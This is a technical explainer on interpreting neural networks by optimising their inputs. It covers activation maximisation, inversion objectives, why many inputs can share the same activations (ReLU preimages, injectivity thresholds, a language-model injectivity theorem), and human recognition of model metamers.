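# Limits of visualising neural networks by optimising an input: non-convex search, the choice of loss, and inputs the activations do not determine

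## How a network is visualised by optimising its input

Input optimisation is a family of methods for studying what a trained neural network has learned. A researcher picks something inside the network, such as the numbers one layer produces for a photograph, and has a computer search for an image that produces the same numbers. The resulting image shows what the layer retained from the photograph or, in another version of the method, what makes one part of the network respond most strongly. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, though researchers have also applied the method to language models and to models that predict brain activity.

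A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour image 227 pixels square gives 154,587 numbers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and each is produced by a unit, or neuron. Φ(x) is the vector of all the activations at a chosen layer, called the layer's representation of x. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier used in much of the early work, has 1,000 units in its last layer, one per category, and 4,096 in each of the two main layers before it.

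Training sets a network's weights. It uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one, and the gradient of that loss, a list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. Backpropagation computes the slopes with the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the loss one layer at a time. The same calculation can continue back to the input, where it gives a slope for every pixel value. Input optimisation uses these slopes to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

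A layer with a single unit that computes Φ(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ illustrates the method. The goal is to find an input that gives an activation of 5, so the loss is (Φ(x) − 5)². At the starting input (0, 0), the activation is 0, the loss is 25, and the gradient with respect to the input is 2 · (0 − 5) · (2, 1) = (−20, −10). Subtracting one tenth of the gradient from the input gives (2, 1), where the activation is exactly 5. The weights, 2 and 1, stay fixed. In a real network Φ is not linear, so one step is not enough and the gradient must be recomputed after each step.

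### The objective

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wrote the search as one minimisation, and later work has largely kept the form:

x* = argmin ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀) + λR(x)

x* is the image x that makes the sum on the right smallest. Φ₀ is the target, the activations that the search has to match. It usually comes from running a known reference image x₀ through the network, so Φ₀ = Φ(x₀).

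The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between the activations of the current image and the target. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the squared distance between the two vectors, divided by the squared length of the target:

ℓ = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

Dividing by the target's squared length puts layers with large activations and layers with small ones on the same scale. Suppose a layer has two units and the target is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. An image with activations (3, 3) is at distance 1 from the target, so its loss is 1/25, or 0.04. An exact match has a loss of 0, and an image that produces no activation has a loss of 1. Because the distance is squared, a loss of 0.04 means the activations are off by a fifth of the target's length.

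R is the prior, or regulariser, a penalty that depends only on the image and not on its activations. The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what one believes about the answer before seeing the data. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted their prior to favour natural-looking images, so they penalised extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. When they made the penalty much weaker, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the images hardly resembled photographs.

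The number λ sets how much mismatch to allow in exchange for a better-looking image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, instead multiply the loss by a number C, so a large C means a weak prior. Their settings for AlexNet run from C = 300 for the early layers down to C = 1 for the deepest ones. Comparing their pictures from two depths of the network therefore also means comparing two strengths of prior.

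### Matching a whole vector or driving one unit

When the target is the full vector of activations that a layer produced for one particular input, such as a photograph, the search is an inversion. The aim is to find what can be recovered of the photograph from those activations.

Activation maximisation has no reference photograph. It looks for the image that drives one unit as high as possible, and in the same framework only the loss changes:

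ℓ = −(1/Z) ⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩

Here Φ₀ is a selector rather than a set of activations, with a 1 in the position of the chosen unit and 0 everywhere else. The inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ is therefore that unit's activation. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss maximises the activation. Z is a scaling constant. If Φ₀ instead holds the positive activations of a real photograph, the search exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in that photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this variant caricaturisation.

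In inversion the best possible loss is known to be zero, because the reference image itself achieves it. In activation maximisation nobody knows the highest value the unit can reach, and without some limit on the input there may not be one. For example, the activation of the toy unit 2x₁ + x₂ doubles whenever the input doubles. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the technique under this name, therefore searched only among inputs of a fixed length. For the toy unit and a length of 1, the best input is (0.89, 0.45), which is the weight vector (2, 1) scaled down. Likewise, for any unit in a network's first layer, the input of a given length that activates it most is a scaled copy of its weights. No such formula exists for deeper units, so their best inputs have to be found by search.

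Researchers can also choose what to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists a single unit, a whole channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image), an entire layer, or the output for a class. For a class, most researchers maximise the raw score rather than the probability. Maximising the probability gives poorer images, which may be because the network computes it by comparing scores, so it can rise without any increase in the score for the class in question. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that to about 0.99, but the image need not contain any more of the first class than before. *Feature Visualization* also suggests that the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

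### One run, step by step

The 2016 paper gives its algorithm in nine lines. To invert a layer for a reference photograph x₀, one first runs x₀ through the network, records Φ₀ and puts the photograph away. Then:

1. Fill an image with random noise, each value independent of the others.
2. Run the image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer, and read off Φ(x).
3. Compute the normalised squared error against Φ₀, multiply it by C and add the prior's penalties. Call the total E.
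4. Backpropagate from E to the pixels. The result, g, holds one slope for each colour value of each pixel.
5. Change every value in the image by an adaptive step against its slope, and pull back any pixel whose intensity has gone beyond twice the typical level.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 300 rounds.

Step 1 uses noise because it contains no information about the photograph, so whatever the final image shares with x₀ must have come through Φ₀, the network or the prior. Starting from a blurred copy of x₀ would invalidate that inference.

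The step in 5 is adaptive because a single step size suits some pixels badly. For each value in the image, the algorithm keeps a fading total of past squared slopes, G ← 0.9G + g², and sets that value's step size to η = 1/(1/η₀ + √G). Values with a history of steep slopes get a smaller η, and values with shallow slopes get one closer to the full rate η₀. The algorithm also uses momentum, so each movement is 0.9 times the previous movement, minus ηg, which smooths out slopes that flip sign from one round to the next. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose η₀ by a rule of thumb. They calculated the step that would reduce a pixel of typical intensity to zero in one move if only the penalty on extreme values were acting (about 1,067 in their units) and took a hundredth of it. The 2014 version used the same momentum but one learning rate for all pixels, which they cut tenfold after a few hundred rounds.

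For deep networks, they shifted the image randomly by a few pixels before each forward pass. After the 300 rounds, they turned off the shifting and ran 50 more at a tenth of the step size, which slightly reduced the final error. On an ordinary processor of the time, the whole process took a few seconds for a shallow layer and a few minutes for a deep one.

The search usually stops after a fixed number of steps, with no check that it has converged. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe 300 to 350 rounds as a conservative choice for everything they tried. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) run 1,000 steps every time, for both convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Erhan and colleagues instead stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

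With C large enough, the average error over 100 photographs stayed between 10 and 20 per cent, even for AlexNet's deepest layers. Images recovered from the first few layers are close to photographic copies. Those from the 4,096-unit layers show recognisable parts of the original object, but rearranged.

### From 1986 to current use

Researchers began optimising network inputs at about the time backpropagation became well known. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, trained a small network to pronounce seven words from a window of three letters. He then froze the weights, set the letter units to a neutral value of 0.1, and ran about 50 rounds of gradient descent on those units to recover a word's spelling from its sounds. He observed that the problem is in general underdetermined. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer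 nets*, developed the same method for multilayer networks generally and reported that its answer depends on the starting point. Twenty years later, Erhan and colleagues optimised inputs to activate single hidden units rather than to match whole outputs, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from an all-zero image and maximised the class score minus a penalty on the image's squared length. Within a year, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the same kind of network.

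Researchers still use this method, with variations. *Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on visual representation learning, inverts its own network by starting with a 28 × 28 pixel image and enlarging it in stages to 224 × 224. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) inverts both vision and language models. Words cannot change by small amounts, so for language models it optimises a table of scores over possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds the resulting mixture to the model. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that activate a chosen internal feature of a language model. Each feature needs its own search, which makes the most compute-intensive search methods impractical. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) maximises the response that a frozen model predicts for areas of the human visual cortex. For a face-selective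 area, the predicted response to the optimised image was about four times as high as to a real photograph of a face.

### Three questions about the result

An optimisation run returns an image that looks equally finished whether or not the run went well. How much anyone can conclude from the image depends on how well the non-convex search worked, which loss was chosen, and how much of the input the activations determine.

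Gradient descent only moves downhill. It will reach the best match if the objective is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Mahendran and Vedaldi state that their objective is generally not convex, because Φ is not a simple function, so a search can settle in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest of all. They defend using gradient descent because it also trains such networks, which is arguably the harder problem. This is an argument by analogy, and it needed testing. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and, to their surprise, mostly got the same pattern, though in far smaller networks than today's.

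Whether a low loss means a good match depends on the loss used. *Hypersolid* uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths, so an image with activations (6, 8) matches the target (3, 4) perfectly. Under the normalised squared error, that image has a loss of 1, the same as an image that activates nothing.

Different inputs can match the target activation equally well. In the toy case, the search from (0, 0) ended at (2, 1). Started from (1, 0) with the same step size, it ends at (2.2, 0.6), where the activation is also exactly 5. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, treats this as a reason to give up searching for matching inputs altogether, since the starting point, the regulariser and the prior end up determining the answer. Mahendran and Vedaldi see this non-uniqueness as the most useful thing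 about the method, because if several different images produce nearly the same activations, the differences between them are what the layer has discarded.

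## Why many inputs can produce the same activations

The two searches on the toy unit 2x₁ + x₂ ended at different inputs because every input on a line gives an activation of 5. A step of (1, −2) along this line adds 2 to the first term and subtracts 2 from the second, so the activation stays the same. The preimage of given activations is the set of all inputs that produce exactly those activations. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so each preimage contains at most one input.

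Losing some information is useful. A classifier should give the same label to two photographs that differ only in irrelevant ways, and one way to do that is to give them the same activations in an early layer. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that this becomes a flaw when a change alters what the picture shows but barely affects the activations.

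### Operations that discard information

Multiplying by a weight matrix W loses information when some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0. Adding v to an input x does not change the output, since W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx. The set of all vectors that W maps to zero is its null space, which has at least n − m dimensions when W maps n numbers to a smaller set of m numbers.

The first layer of a vision transformer, an image model that cuts the picture into square patches, can map many inputs to the same activations. It multiplies each patch by a matrix to get a vector of length d. If the patch holds more than d numbers, some changes to the patch leave the vector unchanged. A colour patch 32 pixels square holds 3,072 numbers, so with d = 768 it can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the vector. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*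 (2024) uses this to construct noise that can be added to any image without changing the model's output.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which discards how far below zero each sum was. The information discarded depends on the input, because ReLU passes on the full effect of a small change to a photograph when a unit's sum is positive and none of it when the sum is negative.

Pooling layers summarise small windows of activations. Max pooling outputs the largest value in the window, so (3, 1), (3, 2.9) and (1, 3) all become 3. Average pooling is a linear map with a null space, so (3, 1) and (2, 2) both become 2.

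Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same output. Instance and group normalisation do the same over different sets of activations, and Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that all three destroy injectivity. Batch normalisation preserves injectivity after training, because it then uses a stored mean and standard deviation instead of computing them from the input.

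If two inputs produce the same activations at one layer, they also produce the same activations at every later layer that depends on the input only through that layer.

### Counting dimensions

AlexNet turns 154,587 input numbers into 1,000 outputs. Near a given image x, the network behaves like its Jacobian J, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input value. For a small change v,

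Φ(x + v) ≈ Φ(x) + Jv

J has 1,000 rows and 154,587 columns, so its null space has at least 153,587 dimensions. A small step in any direction in the null space leaves the outputs unchanged to first order, and any remaining change shrinks with the square of the step size. In a network made only of linear maps and ReLUs, the first-order approximation is exact within a region around x, so a short enough step does not change the outputs.

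This count is a crude lower bound. It does not measure how far the input can move along those directions before the outputs change, or whether the image looks any different by then. Only experiments can settle those questions. The bound is also uninformative in the early layers. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, producing 290,400 activations, nearly twice the number of input values. Whether that layer loses any information about the input depends on the ReLU.

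### The preimage of one ReLU layer

For example, a layer with two inputs and three units might compute Φ(x) = ReLU(Wx), where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Before the ReLU, the units compute x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. For the input (2, −1), these sums are (2, −1, −1), so the activations are (2, 0, 0).

If the first coordinate stays at 2 and the second is t, the sums are 2, t and −2 − t. When t is between −2 and 0, neither of the last two sums is positive, so the activations are still (2, 0, 0). The preimage of (2, 0, 0) is therefore a line segment. The input (2, 1) gives the sums (2, 1, −3) and the activations (2, 1, 0). No other input gives these activations, because the two active units fix both coordinates.

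The point a search reaches on the segment depends on where it starts. At (1, −0.9), with the target (2, 0, 0), only one unit is active and the gradient of the squared distance is (−2, 0), so the search changes only the first coordinate and ends at (2, −0.9). A search from (1, −0.3) also keeps its second coordinate and ends at (2, −0.3).

The same reasoning works for any ReLU layer y = ReLU(Wx + b), where b is a list of constants called biases. Write wᵢ for the i-th row of W. Every input that produces y must satisfy

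wᵢ · x + bᵢ = yᵢ for each active unit

wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for each inactive unit

Each equation confines x to a flat slice of the input space, and each inequality confines it to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) note in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that finding a point in this region is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Because the region is convex, the midpoint of any two matching inputs also matches.

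Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, describes cases where the polytope is empty, a single point or a whole region. Behrmann and colleagues worked out when each kind of non-empty preimage occurs. Without its third unit, the toy layer would map every (2, t) with t below zero to the same activations, so the preimage would be unbounded. In the full layer, the preimage of the activations (0, 0, 0) is a single point. No unit is active, so no equations constrain the input, but only (0, 0) satisfies all three inequalities. Behrmann and colleagues argue that this almost never happens unless someone designs for it, because more boundaries than there are input dimensions would have to cross at one point. In practice, the input is therefore unique only if the active units determine it.

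One study examined preimages, the sets of inputs that produce the same activations, in a network trained to read handwritten digits. The images had 784 pixels and the network's first layer had 3,500 ReLU units. When a test digit activated at least 784 of those units, no other input produced the same activations. Between 723 and 784 active units, some preimages were bounded and some were not. Below 723, all were unbounded. The bounded preimages were so small that the images within them looked the same. In a narrower layer of 100 units, however, the researchers could turn a 3 into a 6 or a 4 without changing any activation.

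### Two layers and bent preimages

With a second layer, the set of inputs that produce a given output may no longer be convex. Lei and colleagues give a small example with a target output of 1. The first layer has weight rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) and applies ReLU. The second layer subtracts the second activation from the first and applies ReLU again.

| Input | First-layer sums | First-layer activations | Output |
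|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1, −2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 1 |
| (0, 2), the midpoint | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 2 |

Two inputs match but the point halfway between them does not, because each on/off pattern of the first layer has its own equation for a matching input. Where the second unit is off, the equation is x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Where both units are on, it is (x₁ + 2x₂) − (3x₁ + x₂) = 1, which simplifies to x₂ = 1 + 2x₁. The solutions form two half-lines that meet at a right angle at (−0.2, 0.6).

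For a deep ReLU network, the preimage is a collection of polytopes, one for each on/off pattern that can produce the target. So when two runs of an inversion both match the target, the average of their images may well not match it. Max pooling alone can cause this, since (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 3 but their midpoint gives 2. Finding a point in such a collection is also much harder than finding one in a single polytope. Lei and colleagues prove that deciding whether a match exists is NP-complete for a four-layer network.

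### When a ReLU layer loses nothing

Puthawala and colleagues show that a ReLU layer without biases is injective exactly when, for every direction x in the input space, the weight vectors of the units with wᵢ · x ≥ 0 span the whole space. *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013) had already given a similar condition. Spanning n dimensions takes at least n vectors, and a unit that is active for x is inactive for −x, so the layer needs n units for x and another n for −x. A layer with fewer than 2n outputs therefore cannot be injective. The toy layer has three outputs for two inputs, so it is not injective.

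With the right weights, a ReLU layer with 2n outputs is enough to determine an n-dimensional input. For example, a layer that outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) turns (2, −1) into (2, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the second pair from the first gives back (2, −1).

Networks start out with random weights. If each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, each unit has a one-half probability of being active for an input fixed in advance, so a layer with slightly more than 2n units almost always has at least n active. Lei and colleagues therefore use 2.1n units. They state the result as injectivity, but their proof only covers an input chosen independently of the weights. Puthawala and colleagues chose the direction opposite to the average of the weights. With 2.1n units, fewer than n are active in that direction with high probability, so the layer cannot be inverted around it.

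Puthawala and colleagues proved that the number of units at which a ReLU layer with n inputs becomes injective lies between 3.3n and 10.5n. *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates* (2024) reports an improved upper bound of about 9.1n. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) translated the problem into statistical physics. They treat the number of units that a direction activates as an energy, and the layer is injective if the lowest energy over all directions is at least n. A non-rigorous method from physics then gave a threshold near 6.7n.

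In October 2026, Xie proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that the formula behind this prediction is correct and that the threshold is sharp. This means that as n grows, the probability that the layer is injective goes to zero below the threshold and to one above it. Rigorous bounds place the threshold width between 4n and 7n, and the more precise value of 6.698n comes from evaluating the formula numerically. At a width of 6.698n, a typical input activates about 3.35n units, while the worst input direction activates barely n.

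For an image of n = 154,587 numbers, 2n is 309,174 and 6.7n is a little over a million. AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 activations, fewer than 2n, so no choice of weights could make it injective over all possible inputs.

The phrase "all possible inputs" matters because pixel values are bounded. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) shows that a layer can be injective on a bounded set of data without being injective everywhere. The toy layer, for example, is injective on inputs whose coordinates are both positive, because its output is then (x₁, x₂, 0). Biases also affect injectivity, since a large enough positive bias keeps a unit active for every input in a bounded range. For a trained layer, comparing the number of outputs with 2n or 6.7n therefore gives only a first guess, and whether the layer is injective on the images depends on the weights, the biases and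 the images themselves.

### Exact and practical uniqueness

A layer can be injective and still be impossible to invert in practice. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With a constant of 0.01, the toy layer sends (2, −1) to (2, −0.01, −0.01) and (2, −0.5) to (2, −0.005, −0.015). The layer is now injective, but these inputs are 0.5 apart and their activations only 0.007 apart. The normalised squared error between the activations is about one part in 80,000, too small to affect an ordinary search. Behrmann and colleagues describe such functions as replacing invariance with an unstable inverse.

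The singular values of the Jacobian measure how strongly the activations respond to small changes in the input. Each one belongs to a direction in input space and gives the distance the activations move, to first order, for a unit step in that direction. Suppose a network takes two numbers as input and its Jacobian has singular values 10 and 0.01. Both are positive, so near this point different inputs produce different activations. Yet if the activations are off by 0.01, the input may be off by 0.001 in the first direction or by a full unit in the second. Recovering the input is therefore ill-conditioned, meaning that a tiny change in the activations can correspond to a large change in the input.

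Gradient descent makes things worse. Call the remaining errors along the strong and weak directions p and q. The squared activation error is

100p² + 0.0001q²

and its slopes are 200p and 0.0002q. A step size of 0.005 removes p in one move, and a step size twice as large would already keep p from shrinking. At 0.005, each round multiplies q by 0.999999. After the 300 rounds that Mahendran and Vedaldi ran, q has fallen by 0.03 per cent. Momentum of 0.9 speeds up the slow direction about tenfold, which still leaves q at 99.7 per cent of its starting value. So the final image keeps its starting noise in the weak direction even though the activations, in principle, determine the right value.

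By switching units off, ReLU can make a layer much less sensitive to some changes in the input. For example, three units with weight vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.02) and (0, 1) together have singular values of about 1.4 and 1. If the third unit switches off, the other two still span the plane, so they determine the input exactly, but the smaller singular value drops to about 0.014. Behrmann and colleagues identify this as a general risk in wide layers, where the units that stay on may be near-copies of one another. Puthawala and colleagues prove that every injective ReLU layer has a positive constant C such that the distance between two activations is at least C times the distance between their inputs, but C can be tiny.

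Large networks behave like the small examples. *i-RevNet* (2018) presents an image classifier with an exact formula for running its layers backwards. For one natural photograph, the 1,000 largest singular values of the classifier's Jacobian accounted for 80 per cent of the sum of all the squared singular values, and the 10,000 largest for 97 per cent. The formula still recovers the image, but a search that used only the activation error would have very little to guide it in most directions, because small changes to the image in those directions barely change the activations.

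A network with an exact formula for its inverse can still be impossible to invert on a computer, because computers round numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) found that this can happen with common designs of invertible network. Ordinary classifiers have no such formula. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) found that standard residual networks, a widely used type of image classifier, were not invertible after training on small photographs, and concluded that invertibility without special constraints is possible but unlikely.

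For input optimisation, practical uniqueness (whether only one image comes close to the target activations) matters more than exact uniqueness. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions stopped well short of an exact match, so any image with an equally small error is as good an answer as the one the search returned. Far more images have an error that small than match exactly.

### A theorem about language models

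*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformer language models almost surely give different activations for different prompts. This seems to conflict with the claim that many inputs can produce the same activations. A prompt here is a sequence of tokens, and the activations are those at the last token in the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token.

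The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the model's components are real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes them near every point. This condition holds for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but not for ReLU itself. The initial weights must come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one over the initial weights, no two prompts have the same final activations, before or after training.

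The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model with one weight θ sent one prompt to θ and another to θ², the two would collide only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a random draw from a Gaussian has zero probability of landing on either value. For each pair of prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates them, so the distance is not zero everywhere. There are finitely many pairs, so the settings that make any pair collide still have no volume in total. Finally, they show that a gradient step cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of weights on a set with no volume, so training does not create collisions.

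They also searched directly for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model they tested. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, was 0.62 apart. In its first layer the closest pair was only 0.001 apart, still far above their cut-off of 0.000001 for a collision. They also reconstructed GPT-2's prompts perfectly from its activations by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accordingly treats GPT-2 inversion as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute.

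None of this carries over to inverting photographs, mainly because of the order in which one picks the weights and the inputs. Consider a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the inputs are fixed first, say (0, 0) and (1, 1), they give the same output only when w₁ + w₂ = 0, which random weights will not satisfy. But once the weights are fixed, the inputs (0, 0) and (w₂, −w₁) always give the same output. The order makes no difference for a finite list of prompts, because one can rule out a match for every pair on the list. Pixel values in an optimisation vary continuously, so there is no such list, and for any weights, inputs that differ by a vector in the null space match exactly. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, stresses that the finite set of prompts is crucial to his extension of the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that components such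 as layer normalisation merge inputs when treated as maps on continuous vectors, and they leave vision transformers as an open problem.

Digital photographs are finite in number, since each pixel value is one of 256 levels, but so are the activations. A photograph of AlexNet's input size takes up 1,236,696 bits, while the network's 1,000 outputs take up 32,000 bits when stored at 32 bits each, so vast numbers of photographs must share the same outputs. The same argument does not apply to GPT-2 prompts. The longest prompt is 1,024 tokens of about 16 bits each, or roughly 16,000 bits, and the 768 activations at its last token take up 24,576 bits, which is enough for every prompt to have its own activations.

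The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the activations of different prompts, so it does not guarantee stable inversion even for text. Von Strauss measured how close prompts come to colliding in models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding them to 4 bits. In the hardest cases, the activations also got closer together as prompts grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which still lets the activations take finer values. Image models can come much closer to a collision. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) describes moving through successive local null spaces until the image looks entirely different but its embedding has hardly changed.

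Input optimisation on a language model can also fall outside the theorem. Onoo and colleagues, for instance, optimise mixtures of tokens. These mixtures are not real prompts and they form a continuous set, so two different mixtures can produce the same activations even in a model where every real prompt produces different activations.

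## How different the matching inputs are

Model metamers are inputs that differ from a reference input but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. Researchers build them and ask people what they see, because counting the directions in which an input can vary does not show what an image looks like after it has moved along them.

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks used as models of human sight and hearing. If such a network discards the same details as a person does, a person should still recognise its metamers. The researchers asked people only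 which category a metamer belongs to, not whether it looks identical to its reference, because people might notice a difference that has nothing to do with the task.

### How Feather and colleagues built metamers

Each search for an image began from white noise, so that nothing in the starting image favoured any category. Gradient descent then reduced the distance between the activations of the noise, A′, and those of a natural image, A, as a fraction of the length of A:

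‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

This loss is the square root of the normalised squared error that Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised, so the same images minimise both. Feather and colleagues used no prior, because a preference for natural-looking images could make a metamer recognisable regardless of what the network had discarded. Each search ran for 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved every 3,000 steps.

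Layers that end in a ReLU were hard to match because a noise input leaves many units inactive, and the gradient through an inactive unit is zero. Feather and colleagues therefore set the ReLU's gradient to 1 everywhere in the layer they were matching and left the other ReLUs unchanged.

A failed search also returns an unrecognisable image, so each metamer had to meet two conditions. First, its activations had to match those of its reference better than chance on three measures: Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation (which compares only the rank order of the values) and the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An error one tenth as long as the target gives a ratio of 20 decibels. The researchers estimated chance from a million random pairs of training examples. Beating chance is an easy test to pass on its own, but the correlations were typically close to 1. Second, the network had to put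 the metamer and the reference in the same category.

A match at one stage carries over to later stages only if no path bypasses that stage. For networks with parallel paths, Feather and colleagues therefore generated metamers only from points where all the paths had rejoined.

### What people recognised

The researchers tested ten vision networks. Five were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other five on larger datasets. The ImageNet networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at the time on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual parts of the brain. For each network stage, the researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing gives 6 per cent correct. On natural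 photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version of the task scored 89 per cent, and the online participants did at least as well.

The two auditory networks recognised words in speech. Both began with a fixed stage that imitates how the inner ear splits sound into frequency bands. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words, so a random guess was almost never right.

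People's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage for all ten vision networks, coming close to chance at the last stages, and it also fell sharply for both auditory networks. Each network classified its own metamers as accurately as the originals. Metamers from early stages closely resembled their references, but many from late stages looked or sounded like noise. For the late vision stages, the researchers found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers.

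Poor optimisation does not seem to explain why people could not recognise the metamers. Other optimisation settings changed how the metamers looked but did not make them recognisable. How closely a metamer matched its target also did not predict whether people could recognise it.

### Which changes to the network or the search helped

Feather and colleagues found the same problem in four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to give similar activations to different crops of the same image. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage. Training on photographs repainted in varied artistic styles, which makes classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape, did not help either.

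When Feather and colleagues added the smoothness penalties from Mahendran and Vedaldi to the search on a standard AlexNet, people recognised more of its metamers, though still far fewer than natural images. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest smoothness setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first ReLU layer met the criteria, so they had to choose a setting for each stage.

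Adversarial training helped more. For each training image, this method computes a small perturbation that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. All five vision networks trained this way had more recognisable metamers than standard networks. Random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit, so training on altered images was not enough to explain the gain. But metamers from the late stages were still less recognisable than photographs.

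Feather and colleagues report these gains as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the variation an intervention causes with the variation left unexplained. It was above 0.85 for adversarial training, above 0.87 for the smoothness prior, and above 0.81 for the advantage of adversarial training over the prior. These values are not percentages of images recognised, but they show that the differences were very consistent across participants.

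The perturbations helped the auditory networks most when added after the simulated inner ear. Perturbing the raw sound wave helped less, and in one of five comparisons it made no significant difference.

Adversarial training makes a network resist small malicious changes to its input, but that resistance does not seem to be what makes its metamers recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, resistance and recognisability were only weakly correlated (0.31, not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that resisted such changes equally well. One began with a block modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, and the other filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, which prevents false patterns. People recognised the filtering network's metamers much more often, mostly those from its intermediate stages.

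Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks generally could not classify late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, but did better on metamers from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks classified correctly were largely the ones people recognised. They concluded that much of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network, and that the task does not require the network to ignore it.

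### Matching several networks at once

If each network ignores different changes to its input, an image that matches a reference in several networks should be able to differ from it in fewer ways. Suppose one network computes 2x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ + 2x₂, and the reference is (2, 1). The input (1, 3) matches the reference in the first network, and (0, 2) matches it in the second. Only (2, 1) itself matches in both.

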